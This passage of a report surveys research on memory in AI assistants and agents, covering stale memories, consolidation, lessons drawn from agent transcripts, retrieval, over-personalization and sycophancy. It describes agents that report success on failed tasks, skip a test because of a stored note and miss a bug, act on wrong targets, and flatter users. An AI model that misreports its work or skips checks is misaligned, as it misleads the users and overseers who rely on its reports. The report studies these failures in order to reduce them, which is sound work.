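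Marking an entry as outdated is safer than deleting it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give memories one of four states and spread state changes through recorded links between them. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the software marks the Sydney address as "superseded". It marks a claim that relied on the address, such as which restaurants are nearby, as "needs verification", and a past decision based on that claim as "historical only". Memories without such links stay active. The software favors active entries for questions about the present, but can still use the old address for questions about the past.

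On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors, while the best comparison method made 29. Most of the gain came from a check at question time for outdated assumptions. Without that check and the correction it adds to the prompt, PACMI made 50 errors on the 100 questions with such assumptions, up from 3. Without passing changes along the links, it made 11 errors overall instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The test also supplied the links, which a real system would have to infer from conversations. A method that rewrote old entries in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly.

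Because every linked memory in this test was affected, the results can't show how often the method would cast doubt on true ones. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* that this could happen often. They simulated an assistant that drew conclusions from facts, some of which later turned out to be wrong. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterward. A conclusion can remain true because it has other support. For example, "User can get to work without a car" may rest on both a bike and a nearby tram line, and a broken leg rules out only the bike.

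Deleting every conclusion that depends on a corrected fact would therefore remove nearly three true conclusions for each false one. Chae and colleagues' system instead worked the conclusions out again, which avoids this loss but takes more work. To reduce that work, the researchers had a model record only the facts that actually supported each conclusion. In chains five steps long, following these links reached only about half of the dependent conclusions but at least 95% of the wrong ones. In full runs, the system had to redo 44–57% fewer conclusions. The test used simple yes-or-no rules with known inputs, and conclusions about a person's life rarely come with such rules.

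### Checking when a memory is used

Unlike a background check, a check at read time can consider the question and use evidence that arrived after the last background run. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, check the draft of an answer before the user sees it. Listing the draft's claims about the user and comparing them with memory works poorly for ordinary requests, because a list of weekend activities in Seattle may never state that the user lives there. With this method, GPT-5.5 found the outdated assumption for 88% of direct questions but only 38% of ordinary requests.

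Sun and He therefore also start from the changes and check the draft against them. Their system lists what has changed about the user, such as a move from Seattle to Austin, and a model judges whether the draft fits each current value. Code confirms that the quoted evidence exists and that the new evidence is later than the old. On the full STALE benchmark, the system raised accuracy from 39.5% to 73.6%, at a cost of about $0.34 per scenario. In a separate timing test, the checks added an average of 5.1 seconds.

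Confirming the order of two remarks does not show that the later one replaced the earlier one. When tested alone, the code accepted all 290 pairs in which the later statement was genuine but the earlier one was still true. The model has to catch those cases, and a weak model may not. When GPT-4o mini did the checking, accuracy on ordinary questions from LoCoMo fell from 60.0% to 43.3%. An earlier version of the system wrongly treated true facts as outdated in 5% to 58% of cases, depending on the test type. The newer version did so in 0% to 5% of cases, but it detected only 87.5% of real changes, down from 97.5%.

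When a memory describes something in an outside system, software can check it against the source. Ren and Zhang store each result with the data it depended on, such as the owner of a phone number, and look that data up again before reusing the result. Across 700 tasks, an agent with unchecked memories succeeded 18.4% of the time after a relevant change, compared with 68.9% for an agent with no memory and 70.6% for one with checked memories. The agent with unchecked memories also acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 runs, for example by paying the wrong person, while the one with checks did so once.

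Checking more data than a memory depends on can cause software to reject valid memories. In 3,271 checks after irrelevant data had changed, Ren and Zhang's method never rejected a valid memory. In a separate simulation, comparing the full state of the data rejected valid memories 41.3% of the time on one type of question, compared with 4.4% for an expiry rule and 2.7% for narrow checks. But the researchers wrote the narrow checks for known types of task, and software can't check a personal fact, such as whether a user's sister still eats fish, if no database records it.

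### Asking the user

The user is often the only reliable source for personal facts. Asking "Are you still cycling to work while your leg heals?" could prevent both a bad recommendation and a wrongly deleted memory, but it is hard to decide when the answer is worth interrupting the user.

Sun and He's full system revised 80% of answers in cases without conflict, mostly by adding a question for the user. Different AI judges rated 56% to 94% of these questions unnecessary and 10% to 42% intrusive. A version that only corrected outdated answers revised 3% of answers in those cases and scored 72.3% on STALE, so the questions added just over one point to the full system's score.

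Models can also fail to ask for clarification when they should. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested them on conflicting memories that the available evidence could not resolve, and found that their main weakness was in seeking clarification. A sensible rule would be to ask only when the conflicting memories lead to different answers and a mistake would be serious. Under this rule, an assistant should probably ask before sending a payment to an account that may be out of date, but if it is unsure which of two cities the user lives in, it can suggest weekend ideas for both.

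### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Later results on STALE are better, but most of the improvement comes from added checks. Without them, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5% in Sun and He's test, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2% in the original study. However, Claude received only short excerpts, and for 42% of the scenarios these did not contain both the old and the new evidence. Questions with false assumptions remained the hardest. Claude answered 21.5% of them correctly when the same attribute had changed and 12.5% when a different attribute had changed.

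*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the scenarios in which one change undoes another, so that an agent returned to a team after an absence. Its method has a model look for events during the absence that could undermine a memory, then verify each suspected conflict. Adding these checks raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 70.3% to 88.8%, Qwen3.5-122B's from 28.3% to 52.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 22.1% to 54.4%. The checks gave no consistent benefit where the history stated replacements explicitly.

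CUPMem also seems to do better with a stronger model. On a small subset of the adapted scenarios, CUPMem with Qwen answered 75% of ordinary requests correctly, compared with 43% for the original version with GPT-4o mini on similar changes. The Qwen version scored 80.6% overall, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but used about two million tokens per scenario, four times as many. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or the other leading models of late 2026, which may do considerably better without such checks.

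## Drawing lessons from an agent's past work

An agent's transcript, which researchers usually call a *trajectory*, contains the commands the agent ran, the files it edited and the results it got. An extractor looks mainly for lessons that could help with later tasks, such as which date format a tool rejects, what mistake the agent keeps making, or what rule a team has for naming files.

Software can sometimes check whether an agent's task succeeded. It can look for a booking in a database, for example, but it can't check whether a user really prefers window seats. However, a single "success" or "failure" label may cover a hundred steps, so the extractor has to guess which ones mattered. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces wrong lessons to this guessing.

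A wrong lesson can also do more damage than a wrong memory about one user, because many agents may share a store. If 50 agents each run ten sessions a day, a wrong lesson that stays in the store for a week can affect 3,500 sessions.

### How Anthropic's dreams work

Anthropic introduced dreaming on May 6, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). It is part of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers, and it remains a research preview. Agents on the service write notes to a memory store as they work. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for the feature, explains that these notes pile up duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. A dream cleans up the store in five steps:

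1. The developer chooses one memory store, which may be empty, and between 1 and 100 session transcripts.
2. The developer chooses a model and can add instructions, such as "Focus on coding-style preferences; ignore one-off debugging notes."
3. The service copies the store and starts a background job. In June, Anthropic gave the usual running time as minutes to tens of minutes. It now says minutes to a few hours, depending on the number of transcripts.
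4. The model writes a new store, in which it merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds insights from the transcripts.
5. The developer reviews the new store, then attaches it to future sessions or deletes it.

The dream never changes the original store, so a bad result wastes only the tokens used to produce it. If the job fails halfway, the developer has an incomplete new store and an intact old one. However, notes that agents add to the old store during the job presumably don't reach the new one, which matters more now that a dream can take hours.

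A developer can use instructions to set a focus or ask the model to preserve certain content, but a request like "change sentence X to Y" usually has no effect. The model writes a new store from the old one and the transcripts instead of editing the old text line by line. To correct one sentence, the developer edits the new store directly. A later dream that reads the same transcripts could bring the mistake back, so it may be worth adding an instruction to that dream to keep the correction.

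Reading up to 100 sessions together lets the model find patterns that no single session contains. Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), lists such patterns: recurring mistakes, workflows several agents settle on, and preferences a team shares. Letta's sleep-time agents, by comparison, follow the messages of one main agent. According to the announcement, dreaming can update memory automatically, without the review in step 5.

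A dream can also check existing notes against the transcripts. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of notes on the feature, describes an experiment from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) in which Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had noted a building on the wrong side of the map and kept falling off the same ledge. A dream compared the note with the transcript and corrected it, and Claude then got past the mountain and reached the next city. It never got past the mountain with the wrong note or without any memory. This single game shows that a dream can correct a note, but not how often it does. Anthropic also warns that if a dream promotes a wrong note to the text that every session loads, the mistake spreads to all of them.

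### Harvey's sixfold improvement

The best-known result for dreaming comes from Harvey, which uses Managed Agents for legal drafting. Anthropic reports that completion rates in Harvey's own tests rose about sixfold after Harvey's agents began remembering file-type workarounds and tool-specific patterns.

The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, the number of tasks or the definition of a completed task. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, Harvey's agents must have started at about 17% or lower. A rise from 2% to 12% would fit the claim, as would one from 15% to 90%.

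It is also unclear whether the agents in the comparison had ordinary memory without dreaming or no memory. Memory alone might account for much of the gain. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which doesn't mention dreaming, the retailer Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors. A large improvement is plausible if one missing workaround blocked every task with a certain type of file, but a company whose agents fail for many reasons should expect less.

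Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, ran a more controlled test of a similar process. In their system, one model writes lessons after each session without looking at older ones. After several sessions, a second model reads the new lessons and any older ones that the agent recently used, looks up the source transcripts, and writes a smaller set to replace them. The researchers trained this second model with the reward

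reward = success with the new lessons + α × (success with all of them − average success with some removed at random)

where α sets the weight of the second part. Removing a duplicate barely changes the agent's success, so the model earns little for writing one. If a lesson does harm, removing it improves the agent's success and lowers the reward.

The agent succeeded at 41.1% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, which was 7 points better than the strongest other memory system, with a store one-twelfth the size. The trained model also did best on two benchmarks it had not trained on. These results are good evidence for reviewing sessions together afterward, but weaker evidence for Anthropic's product, where the developer picks a general-purpose model with no such training.

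### The memories of coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto memory" that is on by default. Anthropic describes four kinds of notes: the user's role and working preferences, the user's corrections and the approaches they have confirmed, project decisions, and pointers to outside information such as an issue tracker. Claude skips anything it could work out from the code.

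Claude writes these notes during the session, so they are saved memories, not products of background extraction. Each project has a folder on the user's computer with an index and one file per memory. A new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever is shorter, and Claude opens the other files when it needs them. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a lesson can remain after the only text it could be checked against is gone.

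OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, extracts memories in the background if the user turns the feature on. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that Codex waits until a thread has been idle for a while, skips very short sessions, and turns the rest into files of preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls. Developers can choose one model to extract memories from each thread and another to consolidate them. The files include supporting evidence from earlier threads, and Codex removes passwords and other secrets from the text it generates.

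*Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (2026) lists settings that make Codex wait at least six hours after the last activity in a thread before extracting memories from it. Codex also ignores threads older than 30 days and drops memories from consolidation after 30 days without use. Dropping unused memories could discard a lesson about a task that a team does once a quarter.

Background work can use up a developer's quota too. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an add-on that captures the user's screen and has Codex summarize recent activity into memories. One user found that the add-on had generated 572 summaries and used 16% of a five-hour allowance while they weren't working. Codex can skip memory generation when little of the allowance remains.

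OpenAI and Anthropic both tell developers not to rely on memory for rules that must always apply. OpenAI recommends putting those rules in documentation that the team maintains. Anthropic adds that Claude treats even written instructions as context, so a team that needs to block an action should block it with software.

### Whether lessons help

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested lessons from both successful and failed runs. After each task, a model judges, without access to the correct answer, whether the agent succeeded. It then writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. For a new task, the software finds the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions.

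The main test was WebArena, with 684 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The researchers compared ReasoningBank with an agent without memory and with two older methods: Synapse, which supplies past trajectories, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which extracts routines from successful runs. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent's model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
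|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank also raised the share of bugs Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 54.0% to 57.4%. On WebArena, agents with lessons took fewer steps, mostly on the tasks they completed successfully.

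Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5% of the shopping tasks with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. But adding failures to AWM lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, so the extractor seems to need separate instructions for learning from a failed run.

The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on these tasks, but more accurate labels made little difference until they were perfect. This is encouraging for developers who can't check outcomes automatically. Labeling errors may matter little partly because a lesson from a mislabeled run can still contain useful advice, such as how to sort a list of products.

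Lee and colleagues found a smaller gain when they tested ReasoningBank with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Across eight sets of tasks, the agent's average score was 79.5 without memory and 81.7 with ReasoningBank. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues gave their agents a fixed set of lessons, while Ouyang and colleagues let theirs keep learning as they worked.

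Another study found no clear gain in completed tasks. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 information about a related past fix for each of 99 software bugs. With a summary or the full transcript, it fixed 22 to 24 bugs, compared with 23 without memory. A short structured document covering the bug's location, cause, fix and how to verify it did better. Combined with a system that supplied more detail when the agent struggled, the document raised the success rate from 24.9% to 27.6%. The increase could be due to chance (p = 0.22), but the combination also cut costs by 17%. The same memory helped mid-level models but made the strongest ones perform worse, perhaps because they had less to learn from an earlier attempt.

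Better models may draw better lessons, though. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's November experiments, the older Sonnet 4.6 stored unverified guesses about why its answers had been wrong, while Opus 5 stored rules it had checked.

### When lessons make agents worse

An average score can hide tasks that an agent could do before it had memory and now fails. Lee and colleagues therefore measure two rates:

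- **Gain** is the share of tasks the agent usually failed without memory that it completes with memory.
- **Regression** is the share of tasks the agent usually completed without memory that it fails with memory.

An agent's results vary from run to run, so some regression is due to chance. When the researchers ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually completed. Agents using existing memory methods failed such tasks at similar or higher rates.

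To find out how much of this came from the lessons, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 355 failures on tasks that the agent had completed in all three runs without memory. It traced 184 of them, or 52%, to a lesson the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 70 cases and right but not applicable to the task in 41. The agent misused the lesson in 45 cases and overlooked a better one in 28. In one example, an agent had to examine an object under a lamp, and its memory contained a false rule that the task ended once the object was beside the lit lamp. The run from which the rule was drawn contradicted it.

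Lee and colleagues' own system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the full transcript of the original run and to an explanation of why that run succeeded or failed. It prompts the agent to follow these links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. Compared with using the lessons alone, adding the links and the prompt cut the regression rate from 6.5% to 4.5% and raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2. Failures due to wrong or inapplicable lessons fell from 26 to 13. Keeping the transcripts therefore helps agents use lessons, as well as helping developers repair the store.

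A correct lesson can also become wrong when a tool changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents schedule an event with a calendar tool that took the participants in a field named "attendees". The researchers then renamed the field "guests" and made the tool ignore the old name without returning an error. One agent used the old name even though the tool's current definition listed the new one. It created an event with no participants and told the user that everything was scheduled.

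Across six models, agents with outdated experience did worse than agents with no experience. When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, agents completed 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience. Even with complete documentation, outdated experience lowered success from 88–100% to 26–49%. Experienced agents rarely looked anything up before acting. The main tests kept the experience in the same conversation, but the same problem occurred with memory files, retrieved notes and stored skills. Having agents check the result afterward worked, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

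These failures are hard to detect from transcripts. With complete documentation, agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. A background process that relied on those reports could count each failure as further evidence for the outdated lesson. Rewriting can also turn good lessons into bad ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* found that even GPT-5.5 eventually did worse with a memory it managed itself than with none.

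### How one failed test becomes a bad rule

Lessons about checking work are particularly risky, because an agent that follows a bad one can miss the very errors that would show the lesson is bad. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that relied on superficial checks from stored memories and missed requirements as a result.

Suppose several agents work on an online shop's software and share a memory store. One of the shop's automated tests makes a refund through a payment company's test server. On June 2, the server is down for an hour. An agent changing an email template runs all the tests, and the refund test times out. Since the template has nothing to do with refunds, the agent finishes the task and notes, "The refund test is unreliable. Skip it." The next five agents read the note and skip the test. A sixth introduces a bug that doubles some refunds, skips the test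 that would have caught it, and reports success.

| Sessions | What happened | Evidence about the test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 before June 2 | The test ran on working code and passed | It is reliable |
| 1 on June 2 | The test timed out during the outage | It depends on the payment server |
| 5 afterward | The agents skipped the test | None |
| 1 afterward | The agent skipped the test and missed a bug | None, but skipping it did harm |

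To catch the mistake, the system needs an outcome for each test run, including the reason for any failure. A label for the whole session isn't enough, because the agent completed its work on the email template and a label of "success" might make the note look more trustworthy. "Could not connect to the payment server" points to an outage, while "refund was $40 instead of $20" points to a bug. If the same code passes an hour later, an outage is more likely. When someone discovers the doubled refunds, changing that session's label to "failure" prompts the next background run to recheck the note.

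Counting sessions would help too, provided that the system counts only those in which the test ran. There is one failure against 20 passes. If the test really failed at random one time in five, the chance of 20 passes in a row would be

$0.8^{20} \approx 1\%$

With a careless count, the system could instead treat the five agents who skipped the test and finished their work as support for skipping it. The system could also require failures on at least three separate days before it stores such a rule, because a single outage could affect three agents at once. But a minimum count would also delay useful warnings. If a command deletes a database, one session is enough evidence to warn other agents.

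A reviewer can give extra attention to entries that tell agents to skip a safeguard. On Managed Agents, Anthropic logs which agent and session each memory came from, so the reviewer could trace the note to June 2 and find the timeout. A better entry would be "On June 2, 2026, the refund test timed out while the payment server was down. If this happens again, check the server and rerun the test." Developers can also make the shared store read-only for working agents and give each agent a private one for new notes. The mistake would then stay with one agent until someone reviewed it.

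Developers can also test a lesson before storing it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and that narrowing the conditions for using a lesson could often remove the harm while keeping the benefit. Their system tries each lesson temporarily and stores it only if

gain ≥ η, failure rate ≤ δ, and damage ≤ β

The system tests each lesson against limits that the developer sets for gain, failure rate and damage. Gain is the average improvement on tasks where the lesson should help. The failure rate is measured on cases the system chooses to expose an overly broad lesson, and damage is the average loss in performance on tasks the agent could already do. If the failures are concentrated in one kind of case, the system narrows the lesson once and tests it again. Harmful updates made up 3.6% of those it stored.

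For the refund note, one of these cases could be a version of the shop with a known refund bug. An agent that followed the note would skip the test and miss the bug, so the system would reject the note or narrow it. Testing lessons this way requires extra runs for each one and works only where software can check the result. Software can check a shop's refund calculation, but it may not be able to check whether a contract is worded the way a client likes.

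## Using memories in a new conversation

*Loading* means placing stored memories in the context window for a new conversation. The software can load the same profile or list of entries into every conversation, or search the store and load only the entries that match the user's request. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trend among commercial assistants toward loading everything, which is simpler to build.

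Suppose a user has 500 entries of 20 tokens each. Loading them all adds 10,000 tokens to every message, so the model processes 200,000 tokens of memory over a 20-message conversation. Loading only the ten closest matches adds 200 tokens per message, or 4,000 in total. A 1,000-token profile falls in between, but the extractor has to omit most of the entries.

| | Always load a profile | Search for matching entries |
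|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The same cost in every message, whether or not the profile helps | A small number, plus the cost of the search |
| Facts it misses | Anything the profile leaves out | Anything that doesn't resemble the request |
| Irrelevant facts it loads | Most of the profile, for most requests | Entries that resemble the request but have no bearing on it |

### ChatGPT and Claude in 2025

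In April 2025, ChatGPT began loading a profile drawn from past chats. The security researcher Johann Rehberger asked the model to print the text it received before the user's first message, and published the results in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. Six sections concerned the user:

| Section | Contents | Amount in Rehberger's main account |
|---|---|---|
| Model Set Context | Saved memories, with dates | Not stated |
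| Assistant Response Preferences | Assumptions about how the user likes answers | 15 entries |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | Summaries of subjects the user returned to | 8 entries |
| Helpful User Insights | Name, job, city and similar facts | 14 entries |
| Recent Conversation Content | The time, a short title and the user's own messages | About 40 chats |
| User Interaction Metadata | Device, account age, average message length and so on | Usually 17 entries in a browser |

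A model can invent text when it prints its own instructions, and one of Rehberger's printouts mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that never happened. But a second account showed the same structure. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking for four of the sections by name and getting detailed, mostly recognizable entries, including a mention of his fondness for pelicans.

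ChatGPT apparently couldn't search older chats at the time. Rehberger asked three times about specific topics from about a year earlier, and the model had no information about them. Once a chat was no longer among the latest 40 or so, ChatGPT could use only the information about it in the profile when starting a new conversation.

In September 2025, Claude, by contrast, started each conversation with no information about the user, as Willison (2025) confirmed in *Claude Memory*. It had one tool for searching past conversations and another for listing recent ones. Users could see each search, so they knew when Claude was drawing on an old chat. However, Anthropic had just announced a memory summary for Team and Enterprise accounts, and both companies now combine search with memories given to the model at the start of a conversation.

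### Searching for what a plan will need

Suppose a user writes, "Plan the menu for my birthday party," and the store contains "User's friend Priya is allergic to nuts," from a conversation about a hike. Embedding search favors entries that resemble the request, such as the user's date of birth or the tacos at last year's party. If there are enough of those, the allergy won't be among the top results. The allergy matters only because Priya may come to the party and eat something with nuts, and a similarity score doesn't capture that reasoning. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) points out that users rarely ask about their memories directly, so such requests are common.

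Chopra and colleagues address this with *prospection-guided retrieval*, in which a model works out what a plan is likely to involve before the software searches for memories. For the party, the method would go roughly as follows:

1. The model clarifies the request using any memories that match it very closely.
2. It lists likely steps, such as deciding whom to invite, checking guests' diets and allergies, choosing dishes and ordering a cake.
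3. The software searches for each step separately and keeps up to five facts per step, each with a similarity of at least 0.3. "Check guests' diets and allergies" is much closer to the entry about Priya than the original request was.
4. The model revises the steps in light of what it found, and the software searches again. A new step, "order a cake without nuts", might bring up a bakery the user mentioned months ago.

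If $R$ is the set of facts found so far and $\phi(s)$ is the result of searching for step $s$, each round produces

$R_{new} = R \cup \phi(s_1) \cup \dots \cup \phi(s_L)$

The process stops when a round adds fewer than five new facts, or after ten rounds.

The researchers tested the method on MemoryQuest, a benchmark of 535 requests, each depending on three to five facts from a long history. They kept only requests with little similarity to the facts needed. The method found 72.3% of those facts, compared with 25.6% for the graph version of Mem0. Most of that gap comes from other differences between the two systems, since the researchers found 58% when they searched their own store with the original request alone. The full method also returned about 35 facts per request, while the plain search was limited to 20, so some of the remaining gain may come from loading more text.

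On two benchmarks that other researchers designed, the method found only 28.6% and 22.9% of the necessary facts, but the systems it was compared with found fewer. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the other systems in 60–95% of cases, depending on the system and benchmark. The method needs four to five model calls per request, while Mem0's graph version needs two.

The paper doesn't measure how many irrelevant facts the method loads. In one published run, a user asked whether to pre-order a new game. The software found all four facts the benchmark required: an overheating graphics card, money set aside for a trip, upcoming course fees and a backlog of unfinished games. But the first round also returned the user's taste in films and a reminder about job interviews. The answering model has to ignore irrelevant facts like these, which models often fail to do.

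### True memories in the wrong place

*Over-personalization* means using a true memory where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or harmful to the answer. When Willison asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, the picture included a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the California town where Willison lives. ChatGPT explained that it had added the sign partly because the town had come up before. This was easy to fix with one more message, but an irrelevant memory in financial advice could do more harm. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes asking an assistant about real investments and being told how much a made-up stock had gained. The stock came from a mock portfolio Grush had set up for fun almost six months earlier.

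*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often assistants use memories inappropriately. It tested six models on 1,700 questions written for 20 simulated users, running each model without memory and with four ways of retrieving memories. Some questions had nothing to do with the user, such as a cooking enthusiast asking about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Others tested for excessive agreement or for similar answers to different questions. Memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

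For GPT-4o mini, the score on completely unrelated questions was 99.9 without memory. It fell to 77.6 with a plain search of past conversations and to 38.0 with MemU, a system that builds summaries of the user. The score without memory is bound to be nearly perfect because a model can't bring up facts it doesn't have, so the differences between memory systems are more informative. MemOS answered more questions about past conversations than plain search (77.9% against 48.7%), but it also over-personalized more.

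The researchers found two likely causes. The memory systems returned entries even when nothing in the store was relevant, and the models gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the user's question. A higher similarity threshold would remove some of those entries, but not the ones that closely resemble a question and still shouldn't affect the answer. On questions designed to tempt the model to use such memories, MemU's results had an average similarity of about 80%.

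Profiles may cause more trouble than retrieved conversations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a profile, retrieved conversations, both or neither. Each table cell gives the score with neither, then with only the profile, then with only retrieved conversations. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Leaves out irrelevant details | Covers useful options | Resists siding with the user |
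|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 / 86.3 / 100 | 87.4 / 34.2 / 66.4 | 76.2 / 10.3 / 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 / 26.5 / 99.3 | 86.2 / 40.1 / 46.4 | 49.0 / 1.2 / 52.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 / 10.7 / 98.6 | 71.3 / 37.0 / 54.4 | 55.1 / 0.9 / 44.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 / 60.0 / 91.4 | 77.8 / 50.4 / 53.0 | 100 / 46.5 / 58.0 |

Retrieved conversations led to few irrelevant details in the tests by Wang and colleagues, whereas retrieval did badly in those by Hu and colleagues. One probable reason is that Wang and colleagues had a model decide from the question alone whether to search at all. Their comparison also varied the content as well as the loading method. The profile listed ten attributes, including the user's age, health, emotional state and preferences, while the retrieved text consisted of whole conversations. A profile with less personal content might do less harm.

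### Agreeing with a user the model knows

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether memory makes it worse. The researchers collected two weeks of real chats from 38 US college students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, all of which the forum had judged to be the fault of the person asking. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

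| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

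For three models, the profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the chats it was made from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that came with the profile may matter more than the facts in it. Other results support this. How accurately a model judged the user's personality made no significant difference, and even unrelated artificial chats raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. A developer might therefore reduce sycophancy by changing how the prompt introduces the profile, without deleting anything from it. The researchers made the profiles with their own simple prompt, so the numbers may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

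The facts do seem to matter when the question is about opinions. The students also rated explanations of political topics, and found that answers written with their chats in context reflected their views more closely only if the model had inferred those views accurately. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by reversing a preference in the profile, and the answer switched sides in 94.8% of cases.

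Memory can also change answers to factual questions. In one example from *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user says that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks neutrally whether it is. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 74.3% of questions like this correctly without memory, and 56.3–63.4% with it, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. *MemSyco-Bench* also traced the causes of errors across all its tests for three of the systems. In about 61% of the errors, the system had retrieved the relevant memory and the model had still answered wrongly, so a better search would not have prevented them.

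### The same few ideas

Users who are stuck often open a new conversation to get a different answer. Willison does this when a model gets stuck in a loop while fixing a bug, and worried that memory would carry the failed approach into the next chat. ChatGPT's 2025 format reduced this risk by leaving out the assistant's replies. But memory did spoil a test Willison ran in a new conversation to see whether a model could tell where a photo was taken. The profile already included the town, so Willison had to rerun the whole test.

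In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory narrows the range of ideas across new conversations. They started from 1,000 preferences that real users had expressed in two public collections of chats. For each one, they wrote an open-ended question about the same category in a different situation. If a user liked to write cloud functions in Python, for instance, the question might ask for a programming language for another kind of project, where Python would be one of several reasonable answers. The researchers hid the original conversation among up to 50 unrelated ones, had five memory systems process the history, and collected ten independent answers to each question from six models.

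A judge model then grouped answers that gave the user essentially the same thing. The main measure is entropy:

$H = -\sum p_j \log_2 p_j$

where $p_j$ is the share of the ten answers in group $j$. If the answers split five, three and two among three ideas, $H$ is about 1.49. If eight give one idea and two give another, it is 0.72. The table shows average entropy for two of the models.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
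|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| The full history | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| MemoryOS | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Plain search of past sessions | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| MemoryBank | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| A-Mem | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mem0 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Across all models and systems, entropy was 34.7% lower with memory than with the full history, and 34.1% lower than with no history. With memory, the model gave essentially the same answer all ten times for about 34% of the questions, compared with 6% when it saw only the question.

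Access to the preference can't by itself explain the loss, because the full history contains the same preference. The loss may occur because a memory system picks the preference out of 30,000 tokens of other material and puts it next to the question. Adding more unrelated conversations generally reduced the loss, which fits this explanation.

Users may want some of this narrowing. Someone who always writes in Python may be glad to hear about Python again, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a preference applies to a given question. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only options that a judge considered useful to the particular user. GPT-5.4 covered 87.4% of those options without a profile and 34.2% with one. It and the other models left out different options depending on the user's gender, age and physical health, sometimes along stereotypical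 lines.

### What personalization adds

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on the harms and benefits of memory, loading 4 to 16 memory entries in each case. In 200 cases, the entries came from an unrelated area of the user's life. In another 200, they contained beliefs or traits that shouldn't have affected the answer. In the last 100, the model needed the entries to answer well. The table shows how often each model failed.

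| Model | Used an unrelated memory | Deferred to the user's beliefs or traits | Didn't fully use a helpful memory |
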